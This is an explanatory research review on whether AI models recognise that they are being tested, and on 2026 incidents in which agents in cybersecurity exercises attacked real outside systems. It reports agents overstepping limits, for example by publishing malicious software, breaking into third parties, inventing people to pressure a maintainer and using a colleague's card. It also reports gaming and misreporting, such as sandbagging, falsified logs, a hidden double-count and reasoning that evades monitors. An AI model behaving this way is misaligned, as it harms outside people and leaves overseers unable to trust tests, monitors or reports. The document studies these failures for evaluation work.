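Sheahan and Carroll tested 15 models from four companies on WildChat, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply contained anything objectionable. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, a tool from Anthropic that tests models in invented scenarios, and the two methods ranked these models almost identically (a correlation of 0.97). Petri's scenarios are meant to provoke serious misbehaviour such as deception and resistance to oversight, while most WildChat conversations are ordinary. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that WildChat may pick up a general tendency that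 also appears in serious cases, or that common faults such as invented facts may largely determine Petri's overall scores. The agreement between the two tests doesn't show which explanation is right. They also had no access to the other companies' production traffic, so they could not check either ranking against real use.

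## Whether agents recognise a test and behave differently

### Software that detects its tests

Security analysts run suspicious programs on simulated machines, where the programs can do no damage. If a malicious program detects the simulator and does nothing harmful, analysts may conclude that the program is safe.

In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that recognised the official emissions test. In that test, a car stands on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed pattern of speeds, so its wheels turn while the steering wheel stays still. When the software detected such conditions, it ran the emissions controls fully. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted many times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust of cars on the road.

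The laboratory had measured the exhaust correctly, and more precise instruments would not have helped. A pass in simulation carries over to the target only if the program behaves the same whether or not someone is testing it. A language model may behave differently during a test even if nobody has written code to detect the test.

Researchers have studied whether a model can tell a test from real use, whether it mentions the difference unprompted, and whether it behaves differently as a result. The evidence is strongest on whether models can tell the difference and weakest on whether their behaviour changes, which is the question that matters most to a developer.

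### Telling a test from real use

Williams and colleagues measured this ability in GPT-5.2. They gave complete records of the model's work to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it to label each record as a test or as real use. The records came from real ChatGPT conversations, simulated deployment (in which the model continues recorded conversations), and conventional tests of misconduct, mathematics, programming and research questions.

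The detector labelled 98.9% to 100% of runs in each category of conventional test as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments. The result is therefore stronger evidence that these tests differ from ordinary use than that the model has any subtle skill.

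Simulated deployment was much harder to recognise. On this measure and two others, the rates for simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones, so the detector labelled at most about 14% of the simulated conversations as tests. The comparison favoured the simulation, because people had originally held these conversations with GPT-5.2 itself and the simulation added only one reply.

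Small open models are worse at this. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 of them on 500 chat transcripts from a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues. It measured AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, while people in the 2025 study scored 0.819. Twenty-four of the models did better than chance. Training a model to follow instructions raised its score by 0.05 to 0.17, while making it ten times larger raised it by about 0.07.

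Even these scores overstate what the models understood. In another experiment, Nayan and colleagues varied the format and purpose of prompts independently, so that some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some test questions looked like casual chat. The best score fell to 0.622. Gemma 2 9B dropped from 0.676 to 0.508 because it had relied mostly on the benchmark format rather than the purpose.

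In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tried to remove such clues from tests of coding agents. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. They intercepted the requests that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, sends to its model, used them to work out how its tools operate, and built an imitation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user and wrote the tools' results. The tasks were summaries of jobs that AISI staff had given to the real Claude Code.

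Three Claude models could barely tell simulated records of ordinary work from real ones. They compared pairs, one real and one simulated, and picked the record more likely to be a test. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 was right 62% of the time, and the other two did worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

It was far less convincing in the scenarios the team wanted to test. In these, the agent helps with safety research at an AI company and has opportunities to sabotage it, for example while reducing another model's tendency to protect itself. When asked, all three models could tell these scenarios from AISI's real work, and they often pointed to the high stakes. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, a summary of the study, concludes that the new tools mostly removed the clues in the environment but not those in the task. More realistic tools cannot fix this, because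 the task would look unusual even if it were real. AISI reached the same conclusion about newer models in July 2026, in its contribution to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

### What models write without being asked

A model that can recognise a test when asked may still work through one without considering whether it is being tested. Researchers check for this by searching its chain of thought and its answers for remarks about being tested. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly about a test of its conduct in 0.018% of real conversations, and in 1.2% and 26.8% of cases in two groups of misconduct tests. They found no such reasoning in tests of skill, although the detector had classified nearly all of those as tests.

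They also measured a broader habit, metagaming, which OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026) defines as reasoning about rewards, grading or monitoring that lie outside the story of the task. A coding agent is metagaming if it reasons about whether hidden tests will detect a shortcut, even if it never considers whether the job is real. GPT-5.2 showed metagaming in 62% to 76% of runs in the misconduct tests and in 0.12% of real conversations.

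The table below compares how often several models raised the possibility that they were being tested. The Claude figures come from runs with chain of thought switched on. The figures from OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra include tests by Apollo Research, a company that looks for deception and sabotage by AI models.

| Model | Setting | Share of runs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Two groups of misconduct tests | 1.2% and 26.8% | Williams and colleagues |
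| GPT-5.2 | Real ChatGPT conversations | 0.018% | Williams and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Simulated AI research | 36.3% | Souly and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5, pre-release | Simulated AI research | 17.1% | Souly and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research's tests | 27.7% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research's tests, same reasoning effort | 41.1% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated coding work at OpenAI | 9.6% | OpenAI |
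| Several earlier models | The original coding work | 0.76% | OpenAI |

The tests and monitors differ between settings, so only rows from the same setting are comparable. Newer models do not always raise the possibility of a test more often than older ones. Opus 4.5 raised it less often than Sonnet 4.5, while Anthropic reports significantly higher rates for Claude Sonnet 5 than for earlier models.

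The last two rows suggest that simulated coding work is easier to recognise than simulated chat. Astra mentioned a test more than twelve times as often as the models that had done the original work. Part of that gap may be specific to Astra, because GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned one in only 2.8% of runs on the same tasks. However, OpenAI found almost identical rates of metagaming in real and simulated coding work.

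In AISI's test software, the model that runs the test can rewind a conversation and try another approach, and it often does so when the tested model mentions a test. The final version therefore contains fewer such remarks than the whole run. Souly and colleagues report figures for the final version, for all versions together, and for whether a remark appeared in any version.

A model that never mentions a test may still have recognised it. GPT-5 did not mention being tested in AISI's scenarios, but AISI could not read its chain of thought. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined the activations of six open models. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They used 16 pairs of prompts, one mentioning a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences in activations between the paired prompts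 to find a direction from "test" to "real use" in each model's activation space.

They then scored other prompts along this direction. In the best layer of each model, the score distinguished honesty-test questions from real chats with an AUROC above 0.7, though the questions and chats also differ in style, so the score may partly reflect format. At least 93.9% of each model's written outputs on the honesty test contained no sign that the model recognised the test, and the internal score barely predicted which outputs would contain one. The correlation between the score and such signs never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models a random direction did better. Developers may therefore reach different conclusions about the same model depending on whether they count written remarks or read activations.

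### How much recognition could distort a result

The damage to a test depends on how often the model recognises it and on how much its behaviour changes when it does. Let *d* be the share of test runs that the model takes for tests, and *f* the share of real tasks that it takes for tests. Suppose it misbehaves at rate *a* when it believes it is being tested and at rate *b* when it does not. Then:

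Real rate of misbehaviour − rate in the test = (*d* − *f*) × (*b* − *a*)

For GPT-5.2's detector, *d* was at least 98.9% and *f* was 5.38%. Suppose a model with the same *d* and *f* never misbehaves when it believes it is being tested, but misbehaves in 1% of other tasks. It would misbehave in at most 1.1% × 1% = 0.011% of test runs and in 94.62% × 1% = 0.946% of deployment tasks, a rate at least 86 times as high.

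If the developer instead uses a simulated deployment that the model takes for a test only 14% of the time, the measured rate is 0.86%, close to the real rate. The model still behaves better when it believes it is being tested, but that belief is now nearly as rare in the simulation as in real use.

Under the formula, if *a* equals *b*, a model can recognise every test without affecting the result. If *a* is larger than *b*, perhaps because the model is careless when it thinks nothing is real, the test makes it look worse than it is. The calculation assumes that a model doing a task acts on the same judgement it would give if asked. This assumption probably overstates the problem for GPT-5.2, which seldom mentioned tests in its reasoning.

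### Experiments on behaviour

The simplest way to estimate the difference between *a* and *b* is to tell a model that it is being tested and see how its behaviour changes. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests, both unaltered and with four framings. The models complied with 18.0% of the unaltered requests on average, compared with 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the answer and 12.2% when told that the situation was real.

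A model that behaves well only in tests should comply more often when told that the situation is real. Here, average compliance was one percentage point lower when models were told the situation was "real" than when they were told it was "graded". Both phrases may have made the models more careful.

Individual models reacted much more strongly. Of the 140 combinations of model and framing, 21 showed a statistically significant change in compliance. One model's compliance fell by 44.3 points under one of the two framings above. Describing the situation as hypothetical raised Qwen2-7B's compliance by 30.1 points, although the average over all 35 models hardly changed.

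In a larger experiment on one DeepSeek model, counting only refusals would have overstated how much less cautious the model was when the task was hypothetical instead of real. Across 2,587 pairs of prompts, outright refusals fell from 16.5% for real tasks to 10.7% for hypothetical ones, but compliance rose only from 11.2% to 11.4%. Ambiguous answers replaced most of the lost refusals.

Telling a model that it is being tested is also different from the model working it out. Some researchers therefore change the model's activations directly, a method called steering. Heidari and colleagues added their "test" direction to the activations of several open models while the models were generating text. The models then wrote about being tested more often, with one model's score rising by up to 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 3, but the experiment did not measure whether they behaved better. Anthropic's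 *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, a frontier model, reports that steering against the model's internal signs of being graded changed how it communicated in coding tasks. These signs were also less common in deployment settings.

OpenAI's study of metagaming followed one model, o3, through training. One stage rewarded only skill and included no training on tests of conduct. During that stage, the share of runs in such tests where o3 explicitly remarked on being in a test of conduct rose from 2% to 20.6%. Metagaming also grew in a test where the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain the wider increase.

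Misconduct did not follow one pattern as metagaming increased. In a test that asks the model to give a safety board a copy of its private survey answers, o3 reasoned more and more about oversight, but falsified the copy about as often as before. Between the end of this stage and release, two other tests moved in opposite directions:

| Test | Runs with metagaming | Runs with misconduct |
|---|---|---|
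| Falsifying a log to avoid a penalty | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Deliberately scoring badly so as not to lose abilities | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

In both tests, metagaming and misconduct rose or fell together. If recognition mainly made the model behave well, one would expect misconduct to fall as metagaming rose. But training changes many things at once, so these figures don't show that one caused the other. The improvement in the log test may mean that the model became more honest or that it learned to leave such reasoning out of its chain of thought, and OpenAI has not yet been able to tell which.

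OpenAI ran two versions of the bad-scores test. The original tells the model that it will not be deployed if it scores above a certain level, while in the other version scoring below that level blocks deployment. Reasoning about the test increased during training only in the original version, where the model had a reason to do badly. Models may therefore reason about a test partly to work out what they can gain from it, and not just because they notice it.

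OpenAI reports that an earlier study by Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment" causally influenced how often o3 misbehaved.

### Whether suspicion explains GPT-6 Astra's good results

Improvements in the latest models' test results are harder for developers to interpret when the models may have recognised the test. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, Astra took severe unwanted actions about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also mentioned a test more often, so its suspicion that it was being tested might explain the difference.

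The published figures limit how much Astra's written suspicions of being tested could explain its lower rate of severe actions compared with Sol. If those suspicions had prevented every severe action in the 9.6% of runs where they appeared, all 34 of Astra's severe actions would have happened in the other 49,000 or so of its 54,218 runs, a rate of 0.069%. That is still about half of Sol's overall rate of 0.135%. When OpenAI left out every task on which either model had mentioned a test, Astra had about 57% fewer severe actions than Sol, compared with 53% fewer on all tasks.

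Neither calculation covers cases where Astra suspected a test but did not mention it in its chain of thought. Such cases are plausible because OpenAI also found that Astra had more control over its chain of thought than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it.

Recognising a test did not reliably prevent misconduct in OpenAI's other tests. In one, OpenAI gave the models very difficult hacking exercises and planted an easier target, which they had no permission to attack, in the surrounding systems. Sol attacked it in 55.4% of runs, although it sometimes discussed in its reasoning how the trap was constructed. Astra never attacked it. Much of Astra's metagaming in this test was about whether the exercise was deliberately impossible.

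An AISI test of Astra raised the opposite concern, that a model may behave worse because it thinks nothing is real. Language models simulated the internet while Astra worked on a difficult security exercise. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, for instance by contributing malicious code to someone else's software project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

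Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the 60 attacks are weak evidence of what it would do on the real internet. AISI has begun further experiments to test this. The large effect of the instructions is useful to a developer either way, but it was measured in the same simulation.

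Anthropic has looked for signs that models suspect a test without writing it down, using a tool that translates activations into short English descriptions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a long simulated conversation with a user who had become very dependent on the model. The model responded well, declining to make major decisions for the user and suggesting a therapist. Nothing in the prompts or replies mentioned a grader, but the tool's descriptions included "reward-model scoring example".

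In another case, Claude Opus 5 was checking expenses and noticed that two rules applied to the same receipt, so adding both charges would count it twice. In its visible reasoning, it planned to mention the overlap, but the tool's output at that point included the phrase "the grader likely won't care". The final report gave the double-counted total and didn't mention the overlap. Anthropic also found cases in which Mythos 5.1 internally treated its surroundings as fake and as a chance to take an unauthorised action, and then took that action.

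In these examples, silent recognition of a test accompanied both good and bad behaviour. The examples are not enough to estimate how often each occurs, because Anthropic mainly examined early versions of the models and focused on records that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning.

### Is recognition a problem in itself?

A model that concludes it is being tested is often right, and a model that could not tell an exam question from a customer's request would be less useful. OpenAI says metagaming does no harm in itself. A model that notices a test might go on behaving as it otherwise would, just as an honest employee keeps working honestly after noticing an inspector.

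Souly and colleagues also argue that if the tasks in a test match those in deployment, anything in a task that makes the model suspicious will do so equally often in both. In the formula above, *d* then equals *f*, and the test remains representative however suspicious the model is.

This defence works for ordinary coding jobs, but it is weaker for the rare, dangerous situations that misconduct tests imitate. Developers have few real examples of these, so they can't easily check whether models suspect a test as often in real situations as in simulated ones. And a model that treats every dangerous situation as a test may act recklessly in deployment, as some agents have done after mistaking the real internet for a simulation.

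The comparison with the honest employee is circular, because the test is supposed to establish whether the model behaves well when unobserved. A model that always behaves well and one that does so only under observation produce the same results in any test that both recognise. The difference would show only in deployment, and perhaps only in part of it. OpenAI gives the example of a model that follows the rules because someone may be monitoring it. Such a model might infer that nobody was watching if it worked for a customer whose data the provider does not keep.

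So far there is little sign of this in practice. OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of sampled staff coding conversations and 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies, and none of the confirmed cases showed awareness of the deployment environment. Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with safety research in AISI's simulated scenarios, and it also refused in real work, when an AISI researcher asked it to help format descriptions of those scenarios. This is only an anecdote, but it shows that behaviour may carry over to real work even when the model can recognise the test.

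Training models not to mention tests would be a poor solution. OpenAI warns that penalising a model for reasoning about being tested may only teach it to hide that reasoning, which would lower the measured rate of test recognition without making the test more reliable.

Some evaluators have instead declined to draw conclusions from tests that models recognised. In October 2025, Anthropic chose not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model had shown clear signs of recognising all three scenarios as tests, and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour in them to represent what it would do in a real emergency. Apollo Research similarly did not treat Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence that the model was well behaved, because Astra often recognised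 the tests and there had been little time for testing. Astra mentioned being tested in 50.6% of runs at the highest reasoning effort. In one of Apollo's tests, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol.

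## Incidents that simulated tests did not foresee

In July and August 2026, Anthropic and AISI disclosed that AI agents taking cybersecurity tests had acted against computers and people outside the tests. The agents were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to find hidden data, the flag, on a network of practice machines. The testers had switched off the filters that normally stop released models from hacking, so these incidents did not come from ordinary use. But they gave researchers a rare chance to compare agents' behaviour on the real internet with their behaviour in simulations of the same situation.

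### Four incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three incidents on 30 July. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. In August it found a fourth incident in records that the search had missed. Its much fuller assessment, published in September, covers seven runs by four models. One outside company had built all the exercises. The agents were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave them access.

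| Model | How it left the exercise | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Early in the run, it found login details that gave it internet access | Published malicious software that 15 outside machines installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| An internal research model | Its practice machine shut down after 24 hours, and it went looking for it | Broke into an unrelated party's system | It recognised a real company and stopped |
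| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It searched for the fictional target company and found a real one with nearly the same name | Downloaded users' data and, in one run, deleted an account | In that run, the company's system stopped responding |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its practice machine unreachable | Entered an outsider's machine and read one person's private information | It reached its limit on text |

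The early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its impossible task, but a fault in the test software kept the run going. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million records from a much wider range of tests and training runs and found no other incident of similar severity.

### The British case

UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, explains that the testers deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a skilled human attacker. The testers ran one exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to put pressure on the project's maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

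Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 that Mythos 5 attempted, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The tenth was among the 35 that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted.

The set-up contributed to the attacks. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe the task had no permitted solution. But bad instructions are only part of the explanation, because in some runs the agent had everything it needed for a proper solution and still went outside the task. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, called the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and missing filters, but AISI had not expected them. It had accepted the same risk with earlier models and admits that it did not reconsider soon enough as models improved.

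### What the audits had missed

Anthropic audits its models before release, partly by having another model place them in invented scenarios. These audits had revealed milder versions of the misconduct but gave no warning of anything this severe. In a simulated business, for example, Claude Fable 5 had described price fixing as unethical, then found reasons to do it and fixed prices. But Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Similarly, an engineer who never simulates a broken sensor will not find out from the simulator that the firmware waits forever for the sensor to respond.

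The audits also gave little help with a decision that Anthropic now regrets. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first was trained on a few kinds of task meant to teach it where to stop, such as deliberately impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. The second was not, and staff found it more pleasant to use. The second version scored slightly worse in the audits, but the difference was no larger than those Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs, so the company released it. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out this training probably helped make Mythos 5 unusually reckless. If the two versions differed mainly in how they handled impossible tasks, an audit with few such tasks would have shown almost no difference.

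### What the agents took to be real

In July, Anthropic said its agents seemed to have attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the simulation. In September, it considered that claim too strong because it was based on what the models wrote in their reasoning.

To check Mythos 5's stated belief, the researchers showed fresh copies of the model each tool result from the incident separately. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly recognised a result as a sign of the real internet only three times, in about 1% of its actions. The researchers also paused the record at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Soon after choosing its plan, it acknowledged that it might in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the malicious software, it almost never did, although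 it had seen more evidence that the internet was real.

Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's investigation of its own case, reached a similar conclusion. For instance, Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be a simulated character because the project showed signs of AI coding tools, although many human programmers use them too. The investigators listed 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them.

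The one-sidedness of the errors is weaker evidence than it seems. The maintainer was in fact a real person, so a model arguing for that conclusion had good arguments to use and less need for bad ones. Comparing Mythos 5 in the middle of its task with fresh copies of Mythos 5 is more convincing, because the evidence and the model are the same in both cases.

### Replays with altered evidence

Anthropic next resampled the incidents to find out what would have stopped the agents. The researchers changed something in the record shortly before a harmful step and let the model continue, while another model supplied any further tool results. For Opus 4.7, they counted how often it acted on the real company's system.

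| Addition to the record | Replays with action on the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| An instruction from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

The unrounded percentages are consistent with 48 replays of each version. If there were 48, the first two rows differ by one replay, and the true rate behind the zero could be as high as about 6%.

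When the researchers interrupted the attack to ask, Opus 4.7 answered 89% of the time that the company was real, but it also answered 75% of the time that it had permission. More evidence that the company was real therefore only confirmed what it already believed, whereas the notice contradicted its belief that it had permission, on which its actions depended. When the researchers asked who had given permission, it acknowledged every time that nobody had.

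Mythos 5 was harder to stop. Adding signs of a real internet just before it committed to its plan raised from about 11% to 88% the share of replays in which it wrote that its target might be real. It still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, roughly as often as without the signs. A line stating outright that the connection led to the public internet stopped the original plan every time, but in 22% of those replays the model then looked for a simulated place to carry it out.

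A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task also worked, but its effect faded within a few turns. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, in 55% with one turn in between, and in 40% with three. Tests on short tasks can miss this problem because the rules appear close to the point where the agent might break them. The Mythos 5 incident lasted nearly 1,900 actions, so a rule given at the start would have come long before the actions it was meant to prevent.

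The internal research model had stopped by itself when it recognised a real company. When Anthropic replayed up to ten actions from that point, the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays, so the one real run had made it look more careful than it usually was. If every further ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have had a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions, but Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent. The model behaved much better when it had a command for abandoning the task without penalty, which it used in every replay within four turns of losing its practice machine.

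When the text of a long run outgrows what the model can handle, the harness has the model write a summary and continue from that. For AISI's replays, Järviniemi and colleagues edited the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools. With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the summary also contained a section forbidding the attack, the model continued it in three of 25 runs.

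Mythos 5 usually answered correctly when the researchers gave it the same clarifications and simply asked whether the attack would harm a real person. Five of the other six models in this comparison also attacked when they said that attacking would do harm. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The gap between the models' answers and their behaviour varied with the question, and was clear in only three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. Still, a developer who asked Mythos 5 what would be wrong with such an attack would have got good answers that predicted its behaviour poorly.

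### Rebuilding the incidents from the beginning

A replay starts from a record in which an agent has already misbehaved, and that record may encourage more misbehaviour. Anthropic and AISI therefore also built new simulated exercises with similar temptations. Anthropic ran its exercise 150 times per model and counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. AISI wrote 100 scenarios, ran most models through each one two to five times, and counted attempts to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

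| Model | Anthropic: any severely harmful action | AISI: attempted delivery of malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not reported | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | not reported | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not reported | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | not reported | 0% |

Mythos 5 has the worst rate in both columns, but the two columns give very different rates for the other Claude models. Anthropic's definition is broader, and the model that ran its exercises tried to provoke misconduct. Anthropic warns that a fixed environment would probably give lower rates, and that it does not know how often impossible tasks or unclear permissions occur in real use.

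The reconstruction can be roughly compared with AISI's original runs on the live internet, where Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in 21% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. Mythos 5 also had the higher rate in the reconstruction. Both models' rates were higher there than in the original runs, even though the reconstruction counted only one kind of action. This is unsurprising because each reconstructed run began with a summary of failed attempts to solve the exercise. With only two models, the matching order could easily be chance.

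Some of the low rates in AISI's column are also less reassuring than they look. When Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 held back, they mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, whereas GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles. A more capable model with the same attitude as GPT-5.5 might have gone ahead. Opus 4.8 also reached its text limit in 153 of its 200 runs, so its 8% rate might have been higher in longer runs.

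Anthropic's other reconstructions show how much the ranking depends on the scenario. In ordinary programming tasks that an agent could finish only by probing or breaking out of its isolated environment, Sonnet 4.6 tried to get out in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Another scenario imitated parts of an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July, in which several of its models broke out of a test environment. None of the eight released Claude models carried out the attack. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic trained to exploit flaws in its tasks carried it out in 38% of runs, so the scenario could at least detect a model that would attack.

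### When the agent is right that nothing is real

In every harmful run of Anthropic's main reconstruction, the agent had written that at least part of its environment was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it treated the computers as real but the people as bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only when they described the environment as a simulation.

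An agent that writes that it is in a simulation is right when it is in a reconstruction. If it has noticed that the messages from "people" read like a language model's, its reasoning is sound, and it has harmed nobody. If it draws the same conclusion on the real internet, it is wrong and the harm is real. A developer wants to know how the agent behaves on the real internet, but can only safely watch it in the simulation.

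How well a simulated test predicts an agent's real conduct depends partly on whether the agent can tell the simulation from reality. Mythos 5 called the real internet a simulation for most of its run, so its conduct in an actual simulation is probably a fair guide to its conduct in a real exercise of this kind. GPT-6 Astra is harder to judge. It correctly stated in 89% of AISI's reconstructed runs that its tool results were made up, so Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main analysis of the replays.

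Even so, they advise evaluators to treat misconduct in a simulation as important evidence, even when the model's output describes the setting as simulated. Models have produced the same output in real settings, so it is poor evidence of which kind of setting the model is in. An agent that attacked the maintainers during a capture-the-flag exercise went beyond its instructions, whether or not the maintainers existed. Such exercises do call for attacks on simulated machines, but these ones named their targets, and the maintainers were not among them.

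Anthropic is more cautious about what its reconstructions predict, but it shares the concern about agents that treat simulation as an excuse. Much of its training takes place on imitation websites and applications, and in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused something reckless or dishonest by saying that its surroundings were simulated. In one case it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card and justified this by saying, correctly, that it was in a sandbox. Anthropic suspects that models trained largely in simulations may come to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. This problem doesn't arise with firmware, because running it in a simulator doesn't change it.

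Such reasoning can also mislead software that monitors for misconduct. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads records after the event, flagged about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged about 50% when Anthropic removed the model's reasoning, in which Mythos 5 insisted that everything was simulated. The company's newer monitors, which can stop an agent while it works, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

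### Why newer models did better

Anthropic attributes much of the improvement since Mythos 5 to training. Its best evidence is an experiment that gave a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 more of the training on where to stop. The researchers scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10 in 12 scenarios, each run five times. The half-trained copy averaged about 5.2 before the extra training and about 2.8 after it, while the finished Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1. Opus 5 scored 1.7 and Mythos 5.1 scored 1.6.

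AISI is not convinced that the newer models are better behaved, because they were also better at recognising its test. In only 2% of runs, Mythos 5's reasoning included the possibility that its conduct was being tested. The newer Claude models' reasoning did so much more often, and they were more likely to identify the purpose of the exercise when asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say whether the lower rates come from better training or from test recognition. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on this point in the British case too.

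A second change in the models could have lowered the measured rate of attacks. In Anthropic's reconstruction, Mythos 5 concluded more often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 that its surroundings were simulated, and that conclusion seems to make harmful actions more likely.

Test recognition could explain the whole improvement only if Opus 5 recognised the test in nearly every run. Suppose it never attacked when it recognised a test of its conduct, and otherwise attacked as often as Mythos 5. To bring the attack rate down from about 60% to 1%, it would have to recognise the test in about 98% of runs. That is possible, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, but it is likely that training caused part of the improvement. Anthropic's reconstruction partly supports this, since Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were less likely than Mythos 5 to do severe harm even when they had concluded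 that the environment was fake. The training experiment cannot confirm it, because the researchers scored the model in simulated scenarios, where the extra training might also have made it quicker to suspect a test.

Both investigations also relied heavily on language models as judges. In AISI's experiments, Opus 5 ran the simulated exercises and classified the results, although it was one of the models being tested. Both investigators had a stake in the findings, since Anthropic had trained most of the models involved and AISI had designed the test that went wrong.

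The evaluator METR is due to provide outside reviews. Anthropic has agreed to give it wide access to records and staff for an initial eight weeks, and AISI is sharing its transcripts. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published either review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which METR published in October, relied only on Anthropic's August report, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication.
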